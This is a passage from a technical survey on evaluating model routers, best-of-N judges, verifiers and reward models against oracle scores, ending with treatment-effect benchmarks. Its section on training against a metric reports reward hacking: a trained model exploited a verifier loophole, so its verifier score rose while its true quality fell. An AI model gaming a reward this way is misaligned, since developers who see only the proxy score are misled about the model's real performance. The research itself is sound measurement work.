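### One recorded answer per model

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Many routing benchmarks record a single answer from each model and count a question as solved if any of them is right. Chen shows that this mixes two quantities. Let $p_m$ be model $m$'s chance of answering a given question correctly. A router that must commit to one model can do no better than

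$$\max_m p_m,$$

whereas the chance that at least one model is right, if they answer independently, is

$$1 - \prod_m (1 - p_m).$$

If ten models each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, the best single model's chance, $\max_m p_m$, is 10%. The chance that at least one model is right, $1 - \prod_m (1 - p_m)$, is 65% if their answers are independent. Reaching 65% would take ten calls and someone able to recognise the right answer. With only one recorded answer per model, every estimated $p_m$ is either 0 or 1, and both formulas give the same number, so an evaluator can't distinguish the two quantities from such data.

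Chen used 30 recorded answers per question from each of 11 open models. The any-correct figure exceeded the best single choice by 0.4 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on the competition problems of MATH-500 and 5.1 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* repeats the exercise for three newer models on MATH-500. The any-correct figure is 97.99%, only 0.59 points above the best single choice per problem. Keeping one answer per model would have given an oracle score between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which of the 30 answers was kept. For one pair of models, the range was 95.2% to 98.0%, although choosing the better model for each problem gains only 0.58 points.

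The same study sampled the smallest model, which was also the best fixed model, three times and counted a problem as solved if any of the three answers was right. This also gave 97.99%, so resampling that model alone reproduces the whole 1.86-point gap. Making this comparison for any other any-correct gap requires only extra samples from the best model.

The problem predates language models. In *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2016), Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown pointed out that when some solvers are randomised, running every solver once makes the virtual best solver, an oracle that picks the best solver for each problem, look too good. The bias increases with the number of randomised solvers and decreases with repeated runs. They proposed finding the solver with the best expected performance on each problem, then resampling that solver's runs to estimate the oracle's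 performance.

### Which way the estimate errs

Recording several answers per model reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it. If five identical models each have a 50% chance of solving every problem, and we sample 16 answers per problem from each, the highest of the five observed success rates on a problem averages 64%. An oracle that picks the highest rate therefore appears to be 14 points better than any single model, although the true gap is zero. The average highest rate is 97% with one answer per model and still about 57% with 64 answers.

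This is the *winner's curse*, in which the candidate with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose estimate is too high. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bias grows with the number of models and, when models err independently, eventually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers. There is no bias on problems that every model always solves or always fails.

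In the researchers' own data, with 21 models, 16 benchmarks and 10 answers per question, the correction is small. It lowers the average oracle score from 89.4% to 88.8%, compared with 82.4% for the best fixed model. It matters more on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, where the oracle score falls from 53.6% to 49.1%, which means that a quarter of its lead over the best fixed model (35.8%) was bias. These corrections extrapolate from 10 answers, and the paper's simulations suggest that the simple square-root pattern holds only from about 50. The corrected figures therefore depend on the curve the researchers chose to fit, which they checked against synthetic data and a second statistical model. Chen gives a general upper limit for the bias, but for 11 models and 30 answers the limit is 20 points, which is too loose to use as a correction.

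These results don't contradict the earlier finding that choosing the best fixed model on the test questions makes the estimated gap slightly too *small* on average, because that finding concerns a different target. Shihab and colleagues prove it for whether the recorded answer is correct. The evaluator observes this without error, so the oracle's score is right on average and luck raises only the fixed model's score.

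When the target is a success probability, chance also raises the oracle's score, because the oracle picks the highest of several noisy estimates on every problem. The oracle's score and the best fixed model's score are then both too high, but usually by very different amounts. For the five identical models, with 16 answers per model on each of 240 problems, chance adds about 14 points to the oracle and 1 point to the best fixed model. The difference arises because the best fixed model is chosen by its average over 3,840 answers, while the oracle chooses on each problem using only 16 answers per model.

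| Target on each case | Oracle's score | Comparator's score | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the recorded answer is correct | Right on average | Too high | Too small on average |
| The chance of a correct answer, estimated from few samples | Too high | Slightly too high | Usually too large |

Estimates from one set of recorded answers can therefore be slightly too low for the any-correct gap and far too high for what a router could gain. An evaluator studying routers should care about the second error.

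### Five training runs of the same model

In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) tested a pool of models in which one would expect little real specialisation. They trained one seven-billion-parameter vision-language model five times on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed. Each of the five resulting models, which they call *policies*, then gave 16 answers to each of 240 test problems.

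The measure is the share of problems that a policy solves with at least a given probability. At the main threshold of 10%, a policy passes a problem if at least two of its 16 answers are correct. The oracle passes a problem if any policy does. Its score was 11.3 percentage points higher than the best fixed policy's.

To see how much of the oracle gap could arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the 80 outcomes for each problem and assigned 16 to each policy. This keeps the problem equally hard but removes any link between policy and success. In the paper's example, a problem has 10 correct answers out of 80, and one policy has four of them, twice the average. Random assignment gives at least one policy four or more correct answers about half the time, so this result is weak evidence that the policy is a specialist.

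Over all 240 problems and 2,000 shuffles, the gap averaged 0.096. It was at least as large as the observed 0.113 in 7.4% of the shuffles, so the specialisation was not statistically significant. The observed gap exceeded the shuffled average by 0.017, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.025.

With 64 new answers per policy, the gap fell from 0.113 to 0.058, and the null average was 0.047. The policies' true success rates hadn't changed, so most of that fall must have come from the finer measurement.

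**A null that keeps quality differences.** Shuffling treats all policies as equally good. If one is stronger overall, the shuffle gives some of its successes to weaker policies, which can inflate the null gap and hide real specialisation. The second null therefore also preserves each policy's total number of successes. It assumes that policy $m$'s chance $q_{im}$ on problem $i$ follows

$$\log \frac{q_{im}}{1 - q_{im}} = a_i + b_m,$$

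where $a_i$ reflects how easy the problem is and $b_m$ how good the policy is. A specialist breaks this pattern by doing better on certain problems than the sum predicts. Once both sets of totals are fixed, the probability of any table of success counts $c_{im}$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{i,m} \binom{16}{c_{im}},$$

so nobody needs to know $a_i$ or $b_m$. A program samples such tables by repeatedly moving one success from one policy to another on one problem and making the opposite move on a second problem. It accepts or rejects each exchange according to these weights.

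For the five training runs, the second null gives an average gap of 0.095, almost the same as the first. The two nulls differ more when the pool also includes five policies trained from a weaker, three-billion-parameter model. The observed gap in this mixed pool is 0.150. The first null gives 0.148, which suggests that chance could explain nearly all of the gap, but the second gives 0.103, and fewer than one in a thousand of its samples reach the observed gap. This result depends on the formula assumed for quality differences. In one simulation where the differences didn't follow that formula, the test produced too many false alarms at a threshold of 20% (33%), though not at 10%.

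A simpler check needs no shuffling. For each problem, the evaluator uses eight of each policy's answers to choose the best policy and the other eight to score that choice, so luck in the first eight doesn't carry over to the score. This reduced the oracle gap to 0.020 when the best fixed policy was also chosen on the first half. When the fixed policy was chosen on the scoring half instead, it benefited from luck and the oracle's choices didn't, and the gap became −0.007.

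### What the test can miss

Subtracting the null average from the observed gap can greatly understate the true gap. Cakiroglu and colleagues simulated pools with known gaps and found that the subtraction recovered only 14% to 35% of any true gap of 0.02 or more. One reason is that shuffling keeps a specialist's extra successes and spreads them over the other policies, which raises the null gap too. True gaps of 0.070 and 0.076 left average differences of only 0.013 and 0.024. The observed difference of 0.017 (0.113 minus 0.096) is therefore compatible with a true gap of about 0.07, and also with no gap at all, so it doesn't establish that 85% of the observed gap is chance.

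The significance tests also have limited power. With small differences added to all the policies, producing a true gap of about 0.05, each test detected the gap half the time. With 64 answers per policy the detection rate rose to 90%, but for a gap of 0.02 it was only 15%. The experiment therefore can't rule out a two-point gain, which could be enough to justify building a router.

To show that the tests and routers work when policies do specialize, the researchers created artificial specialists. They divided the problems into five groups by a feature of the prompt, assigned one policy to each group, and on each problem moved up to two successes from the other policies to the assigned one. Both tests detected the change. A router that looked up similar problems from a validation set gained 0.079 of the 0.146 oracle gap, or 54%. When the researchers moved only one success per problem, its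 gain was 0.037, with an interval that touched zero. On the original five policies, none of five types of router had a gain clearly above zero.

A gap can also pass the null and still offer no gain from routing. The mixed pool passed the second null, but neither of the two routers tried on it gained anything at the 10% threshold. Another experiment used two more heavily trained policies, one trained on geometry and one on a broader set of visual mathematics problems. The gap was 0.054 against null averages of 0.032 and 0.028, which is strong evidence of specialisation. Yet sending each problem to the policy trained on its kind lost 0.009. The geometry policy was stronger overall and passed the low threshold more often even on the other policy's problems. At a 70% threshold, the same rule gained 0.019, with an interval starting at zero.

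### What guessing does on multiple-choice tests

Shuffling outcomes requires repeated answers from each model, because with only one answer per model, a question with at least one correct answer still has one after the shuffle. Multiple-choice tests allow a calculation that needs no new data.

In the eight-model audit by Shihab and colleagues, the best model scored 0.607 on MMLU and the oracle gap was 0.307. The following calculation is not from their paper. Suppose the other seven models guess independently among the four options on every question the best model misses. At least one of them is right with probability $1 - (3/4)^7 = 0.867$. The best model misses 0.393 of the questions, so guessing alone gives a gap of

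$$0.393 \times 0.867 \approx 0.34,$$

which is larger than the observed gap. The same calculation for the audit's other multiple-choice benchmarks gives similar results.

| Benchmark | Best model | Gap if the other seven guess | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.873 | 0.110 | 0.097 |
| HellaSwag | 0.657 | 0.297 | 0.280 |
| MMLU | 0.607 | 0.341 | 0.307 |

So guessing could produce gaps of this size, but the models' overall scores don't show whether it did. The other seven models average 42% on MMLU, well above the 25% expected from pure guessing. They could reach that average by guessing on the questions the best model misses and getting 54% of the rest right. They could also reach it if they have knowledge the best model lacks but tend to fail on the same questions as each other.

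On GSM8K, by contrast, the answers are numbers that a model is unlikely to guess. The other models still solve 59% of the questions that the best one misses, so guessing can't explain the oracle gap there. Random sampling can't explain it either, because the models decode deterministically.

An evaluator could test the guessing explanation by asking each question twice, with the options in a different order, and counting a model as right only if it chooses the correct option both times. At least one of seven independent guessers would then be counted right on 36% of the missed questions, instead of 87%. Models that knew the answers would lose much less. Until someone does this, the best router's recovery of only 7.6% of the MMLU gap isn't strong evidence against the router, because much of the gap may be unrecoverable.

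### The order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and some pools won't need the later ones.

1. Decide what the gap is supposed to measure. If the selector must commit to one candidate before seeing any answers, the relevant target is each candidate's chance of success, and an any-correct score is the wrong oracle.
2. Calculate what blind guessing would give. For numerical estimates, use $(b-a)/(2(K+1))$. For multiple choice with $c$ options and $K$ models, multiply the best model's error rate by $1 - (1 - 1/c)^{K-1}$. If guessing could explain the gap, don't quote the gap as room for improvement yet.
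3. Score a constant answer and the best fixed candidate, choosing both on separate data. In the heart-rate study the constant alone was enough to show that something was wrong.
4. If the outputs vary between runs, collect the same number of answers from every candidate on every case. Choose on one half of the answers and score on the other. Sampling the best model repeatedly also shows how much of an any-correct gap comes without any other model.
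5. Run a matched null with the same number of candidates, the same cases and the same rules for missing results. For success counts, shuffle within each problem, and preserve the candidates' totals if some are clearly better than others. For measured signals, use recordings from other people in the same condition. Report an interval for the difference, calculated over people or problems and not over overlapping windows.
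6. Plant a gap of the smallest size that would matter in practice and see how often the test finds it. If it usually misses, collect more answers before drawing a conclusion from a non-significant result.
7. Train a router, and test it on new cases against a comparator chosen without them. Only this step shows whether the available information identifies the right candidate.

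## Scoring a judge or reward model against the oracle

In *best-of-N selection*, a system draws N answers to a question and uses a metric to choose which one to submit. The metric may be a *verifier*, which accepts or rejects each answer (a set of software tests, for example); a *judge*, a language model that grades answers; or a *reward model*, a model trained to predict how people would rate them. Unlike a router, this kind of selector can choose from all N answers, so the any-correct score is the right oracle.

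If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the oracle selector succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

### What an imperfect verifier recovers

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the matching formula for a verifier that makes mistakes. Let $\tau$ be its true positive rate (the share of right answers it accepts) and $f$ its false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). The system submits a random accepted answer, and it fails if the verifier accepts none. Any one answer is both right and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. The chance of submitting a right answer is then

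$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1 - (1-s)^N\big).$$

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer.

If $p = 0.2$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, then $a = 0.18$ and $s = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26$. With ten answers, the oracle scores $1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.893$ and the verifier scores $0.692 \times (1 - 0.74^{10}) = 0.658$. A single unchecked answer scores 0.2, so the verifier recovers $(0.658 - 0.2)/(0.893 - 0.2)$, or 66%, of the gap between that baseline and the oracle.

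| Answers drawn | Oracle | Verifier | Fraction of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.180 | – |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.539 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.658 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.691 | 62% |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.692 | 62% |

Drawing more samples can't raise accuracy with this verifier above 0.692, because on average only 18 of every 26 answers it accepts are right, however many are drawn. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive the shortfall for a system that keeps sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. Their result implies that, when nothing limits how far the system may depart from the model's usual answers, the fraction recovered is $p(\tau - f)/s$, which is 0.615 here.

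False positives usually matter more than false negatives when right answers are rare. Halving $f$ to 0.05 raises the ceiling from 0.692 to 0.818, while a perfect $\tau$ raises it only to 0.714. The ceiling is also lower on hard questions. With $p = 0.02$, the same verifier can't exceed 0.155, because wrong answers outnumber right ones 49 to 1 before verification.

An evaluator should therefore apply the formula to each question and average the results, instead of inserting the average $p$. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, ran an experiment very close to the worked example. A small model answered 512 maths questions 32 times each and was right 20.9% of the time. Hou reversed each of an accurate grader's verdicts with 10% probability, giving $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$. With a single $p$ of 0.209, the formula predicts a score of 0.70 for the verifier and almost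 1 for the oracle. The actual scores were 0.531 and 0.772, so the verifier recovered 57% of the gap between the model's average accuracy and the oracle's score. The model almost never solves some questions, and on those the verifier has many wrong answers to accept and few or no right ones.

The error rates can depend on which model writes the answers. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks whose more thorough tests served as the truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A false positive rate measured on one model's answers is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another's.

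Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and replacing one verdict with the majority of nine verdicts changed the success rate by no more than 0.3 points. The judges' errors overlapped less on GPQA's science questions, and there using the majority added 4.8 points with 64 answers per question.

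### Failures of supply and failures of selection

A best-of-N system fails either because the pool contains no right answer or because the selector picks a wrong answer when the pool contains a right one. The rate of the first kind of failure is one minus the oracle's score, and the rate of the second is the oracle's score minus the selector's.

In Hou's experiment, supply fails on 23% of questions and selection on another 24%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different balance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, repaired 67.0% of them in one attempt. At least one of eight attempts succeeded on 79.0%, and a selector that combines critics with pairwise comparisons reached 76.4%. The selector therefore recovered 78.3% of the gap between one attempt and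 the best of eight, although the 67.0% comes from a separate run. Selection failed on only 2.6% of tasks and supply on 21%, so further progress depends mostly on better attempts rather than better selection.

To test selection separately from supply, an evaluator can hold the pool fixed and change what the selector sees. Sunkaraneni and colleagues did this with attempts by another model. When they gave the selector more information about the software repository, the fraction recovered rose from 24% to 40%.

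They also prove that repeating a comparison can make a weak preference reliable. If each comparison favours the right answer with probability $\tfrac12 + \sigma$, the chance that a majority of $r$ comparisons gets it wrong is at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. The proof assumes that repeated comparisons are independent, which is doubtful when six out of eight judges prefer the same plausible wrong answer.

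Majority voting needs no judge, but voting over many samples succeeds only on questions where the model's most common answer is right, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains. Iyengar gives an example from the MATH benchmark in which voting stays near 43% while the any-correct score reaches 98%.

### Rescues and harms

A selector can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, separates the two effects by comparing each choice with the first answer drawn. A *rescue* is a case where the first answer was wrong and the selector chose a right one. A *harm* is the reverse. The gain is the number of rescues minus the number of harms, divided by the number of cases.

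Hu tested this in July 2026 on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, with three runs and five answers per question in each run. The first answer was right in 283 of the 594 cases. In another 18, it was wrong but a later answer was right, so the oracle gap was 3.03 points. When a language model of the same family selected the answers, it corrected 5 of these 18 cases but replaced a right first answer with a wrong one in 15 others, for a net loss of 1.68 points. A smaller model from another family made 6 such corrections and 20 such errors.

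Even if both selectors had rescued all 18 recoverable cases, the first would have gained only half a point because of its 15 harms, and the second would still have had a net loss. In 87.5% of cases all five answers were the same, so the choice between them made no difference. The counts are small, and the three runs repeat the same questions, but the arithmetic applies to any small gap. When 283 answers are already right and only 18 are recoverable, a harm rate above 6.4% outweighs even perfect rescue.

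On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the gap was 11.74 points and every selector gained. The figures cover 2,888 cases.

| Selector | Rescued | Harmed | Gain, in points | Fraction of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, same family | 199 | 98 | 3.50 | 30% |
| Smaller language model, other family | 175 | 118 | 1.97 | 17% |
| Tests that a model wrote | 80 | 2 | 2.70 | 23% |
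| Public tests supplied with the problem | 235 | 0 | 8.14 | 69% |
| Oracle | 339 | 0 | 11.74 | 100% |

The model-written tests agreed with the official verdict on only 53% of programs, yet using them broke almost no working programs. The system kept the first answer unless some program passed the tests, which happened in about 36% of cases. The same-family model and the model-written tests had similar net gains, and Hu found no statistically significant difference between them. The model-written tests are still the better choice when avoiding broken programs matters most. Hu treats the public tests' result as an upper bound because those tests may overlap with the official ones, and a check for this covered only 50 problems.

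### Metrics that are accurate where accuracy doesn't help

A selector can't change the result when every candidate is right or every candidate is wrong. A metric's good overall accuracy may come from these cases.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam's audit, *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (November 2026), found an extreme example in image classification. To classify an image, a common method makes 64 random crops of it, keeps those on which the model is most confident, and averages its predictions on them. The method measures confidence by entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one class. Over all images, entropy ranks a crop with the right prediction above one with a wrong prediction 78.8% of the time.

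The next analysis covered only images where the averaged prediction was wrong but at least one crop gave the right one. Entropy ranked the right crop first 50.3% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Selecting crops at random classified 17.17% of these images correctly, selecting by entropy 20.15%, and selecting with an oracle 84.03%, so entropy achieved 4.5% of the oracle's gain over random selection.

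Selecting only images where the average is wrong might itself favour cases with confident wrong crops, which would make entropy look worse than it is. Sukumar and Thayasiyam therefore used a random half of the crops to select the images and the other half to test the score, and the result barely changed. The 4.5% still isn't comparable with a fraction computed over all cases, because it leaves out the images that the average already gets right, and a new selector might get some of those wrong.

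Judges of written answers show the same pattern in a milder form. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would accept. Choosing the answer with the highest grade recovered 21% of the gap between random choice and the oracle.

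Most of the overall correlation of 0.47 came from differences between prompts. If a judge gives high grades to every answer on easy prompts and low grades on hard ones, its grades will correlate with quality but won't help choose among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. Landesberg reports that differences between answers to the same prompt account for 26% of the variance in the judge's grades and 19% in the reference scores. The part of the overall correlation that helps selection is therefore $0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$, or about 0.06.

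Ties added to the problem, because the judge used only about 20 different grades and gave two comparable answers to the same prompt the same grade 66.5% of the time. When Landesberg asked the same judge to compare two answers directly, the fraction recovered on 7,000 pairs rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The pairs included 500 easy ones, which inflate both figures, and the improvement was less consistent with four candidates. The "oracle" here is itself a metric, because the reference scores were stored labels of unknown accuracy.

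### Why drawing more answers can lower accuracy

When a verifier accepts or rejects independent answers, the accuracy of the submitted answer levels off as the number of answers, N, grows. A metric that gives a continuous score can do worse, because the system submits the answer with the highest score, and that score often results from the metric's most extreme error.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, October 2026) describes this as a contest between two maxima, in which selection succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. With two answers, selection improves on a single answer if right answers usually outscore wrong ones. With many answers, the result depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for right and wrong answers.

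Suppose that half of all answers are right. The scores of right answers follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. A right answer then outscores a wrong one 71% of the time. But 2.3% of right answers and 2.3% of wrong answers score above 3, and above 4.5 the wrong answers are about six times as common. Drawing more answers pushes the winning score up into this region. Numerical integration gives these success rates:

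| Answers drawn | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 50% | 75% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest score | 50% | 61% | 65% | 59% | 45% | 21% |

The fraction of the gap recovered falls from 42% with two answers to −57% with a thousand, even though the metric and its pairwise accuracy stay the same.

For normal distributions, the decline occurs whenever right answers have the higher mean $\mu_c$ and wrong answers the larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$. With $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_c$ for the other two quantities, Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as

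$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

which gives about 7 in this example, where the true peak is near 5.

They also used six reward models to score 10,000 recorded answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model. Right answers had the higher average score, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. Accuracy fell with more samples in some settings and kept rising in others. They propose a rule for stopping early that needs no labels. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the higher-scoring one as the right answers. The rule helped in cases where accuracy would have declined, but it would treat wrong answers as right if the reward model scored them higher on average.

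How reliably a metric's highest scores identify correct answers can differ between benchmarks. Iyengar reports that choosing the answer with the highest combined score from Weaver, an ensemble of judges and reward models, succeeds on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% when choosing by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, choosing by Weaver's score succeeds on about 43% of problems, which is lower than the rate when choosing by a single judge's verdict.

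### Training a model against the metric

Developers also use judges and reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely. The answers' true quality can then fall while their scores rise, an effect called *overoptimisation* or *reward hacking*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the ground truth. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. As they optimised against a smaller model, the gold model's score rose and then fell.

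For best-of-n selection they measured the distance from the original model as $d = \sqrt{\log n - (n-1)/n}$ and found that the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. They fitted the curve on up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it on up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$. Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they found no explicit law for the amount of data.

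Gao and colleagues also showed that simple noise doesn't explain the fall. If the score equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true value is also normally distributed, the expected true value always rises with the score. Something else, such as the wider spread of wrong answers in the example above, must make errors more common among the highest scores. The experiment's models are now old, and its gold standard was a larger learned reward model with errors of its own, so it measured how far small reward models depart from that model rather than from human judgement.

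*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) replaces the gold model with a program that computes the correct answer. In the study, a language model explains why a software policy allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role, and there are only 124,416 possible cases, so the program can work out exactly which features were responsible for a decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites these features and no others.

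The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several flawed verifiers, while the exact verifier scored every answer without influencing the training. Before training, they measured each flawed verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. The true reward started at 0.731. Where the table has two values, they come from two runs.

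| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Rewards citing the true reasons, ignores extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Rewards any set of features that settles the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
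| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The verifier that rewards any sufficient set has a loophole, since citing nearly everything always suffices, and the model learned to exploit it. In the first run, the verifier's reward on new cases was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen to 0.667. A developer who saw only the verifier's reward would have considered the training a success.

By contrast, a verifier based on an outdated policy scored answers too low. Late in training it gave rewards of 0.619 and 0.458, while the true rewards reached 0.875 and 0.840. It still ranked answers mostly correctly, and this kind of training depends mainly on how answers to the same question compare. A language-model judge with a selection error of 0.090 did no measurable harm in its single run.

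The damage doesn't depend on selection error alone. A verifier that checks only the decision can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones, yet it did less damage than the verifier with the loophole. Nearly every answer soon got full marks, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. For a given selection error, verifiers whose scores were too high on average also did more damage than those whose scores were too low.

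The direction of these results replicated better than their size. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the loophole experiment ten times with other software, models and settings. The damage was positive every time, and in seven cases it was more than two standard errors from zero. But it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Nobody has yet explained the difference.

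Random errors can do less harm in training than in selection. Hou reversed 10% of the grader's verdicts and used it for both. Selection kept 57% of the attainable gain, while two training runs kept 91% and 106%. The training figures can exceed 100% because the reference is a ceiling model, trained with the accurate grader. Reversing verdicts with probability $\varepsilon$ changes the expected reward from $r$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$, which still ranks right answers above wrong ones when $\varepsilon < 1/2$. Training averages the errors over thousands of answers, whereas selection may submit a single answer that the grader accepted by mistake.

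The 15% noise in the policy experiment did more damage because it applied to each of ten features separately, so about 80% of explanations had at least one feature misread. Errors can also be systematic rather than random. When Hou's verifier checked only the format of the answer, selection gained nothing and training kept 16% and 30% of the gain.

Pairwise accuracy is therefore a weaker guide to training than to selection. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the truth. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They show that some errors are harmless because training already moves away from low-scoring answers. Other errors help when a mediocre answer is common and the best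 one is rare. Training on accurate rewards can then get stuck on the mediocre answer, and a reward model that wrongly gives it a low score prevents this. When the researchers adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors likely to be harmless, it usually predicted the gain better, but the correlations remained weak.

A reward model's accuracy on the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicts how well it does in best-of-N selection. For training, *RewardBench 2* found that it also matters whether the reward model and the trained model come from the same lineage.

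### Which statistic to report

| Use of the metric | What to report |
|---|---|
| Comparing systems by their average quality | Correlation between the metric's averages and the true averages, across systems |
| Choosing between two answers | Pairwise error within each question, with ties counted as half |
| Choosing among N answers | Oracle gap, fraction recovered, rescues and harms, all at the N in use |
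| Training a model | True reward during training, next to the metric's own score |

A correlation pooled over all answers is unsuitable for the last three uses, because differences between questions can produce most of the correlation. Pairwise error is easy to measure and is sufficient for choosing between two answers. Before training, pairwise error and whether the metric's scores are too high or too low on average are useful first checks, but neither can replace measurements of the true reward.

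When a judge or reward model selects one of N answers, the evaluator should plot the success rate up to the largest N that anyone will use. In the example with normal distributions, the success rate is 50% with one answer, 65% with five, and below 50% with 100, so a team that tested only five answers could raise N to 100 without knowing that it would make the results worse.

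## Building data in which the truth is known

Every experiment in the previous section had some kind of answer key, even if it was hidden from the metric being tested. No such key exists for a drug's effect on one patient, because the patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes. To judge metrics for treatment effects, they therefore build data in which they set the effects themselves. A later section covers a similar approach, in which researchers plant known properties in language models.

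### The effect and its oracle error

Write $Y(1)$ for a person's outcome with the treatment and $Y(0)$ for the outcome without it. The target is the average difference between the two among people with the same recorded features $x$, such as age and blood pressure:

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x] = \mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average outcomes with and without treatment. The candidates are estimators, each of which supplies a guess $\hat\tau(x)$. The usual measure of their error is called *precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects* (PEHE), although a lower value is better:

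$$\text{PEHE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\hat\tau(x_i) - \tau(x_i)\big)^2}.$$

*In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) calls this an oracle metric because nobody can compute it in practice. Some papers leave out the square root, so readers should check for it before comparing percentages.

People with the same features can respond differently, so some evaluators score an estimator against each person's own difference, $Y(1) - Y(0)$, when their data contain it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* that this increases every estimator's expected squared error by the same amount, the variance of individual effects among people with the same features. The expected ranking stays the same, but if the variance is large, all the estimators look almost equally bad.

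Real data reveal $\tau(x)$ only if we assume that everyone had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, and that no unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. The data can't confirm the second assumption.

### Where the second outcome comes from

*Semi-simulated* data pair real people with simulated outcomes. The best-known example, IHDP, uses 747 infants from a trial of specialised childcare, of whom 139 received the care. Researchers keep the infants' 25 recorded features, choose formulas for the test scores with and without the care, and generate both scores for every infant. The estimators and metrics are given only one score per infant, but the evaluator has the formulas and can compute PEHE.

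A method called RealCause learns the formulas from real data instead. It fits one generative model of how treatment depends on people's features and another of how outcomes depend on features and treatment. The second model can then generate each person's outcome with treatment and without it.

The Twins data use real outcomes for both conditions. The "treatment" is being the heavier of two newborn twins, the outcome is death within a year, and the evaluator hides one twin of each pair. But the twins are different children, so much of the difference between their outcomes has nothing to do with weight. In the experiments by Machlanski and colleagues, even the estimator chosen by the oracle had a PEHE of 0.317 on Twins. An estimator that predicted no effect for anyone would score about the same if exactly one twin died in a tenth of the pairs, so most of this error is probably variation that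 no estimator could predict.

### Three kinds of usable metric

Without the second outcome, an evaluator has three main options, which Curth and van der Schaar set out.

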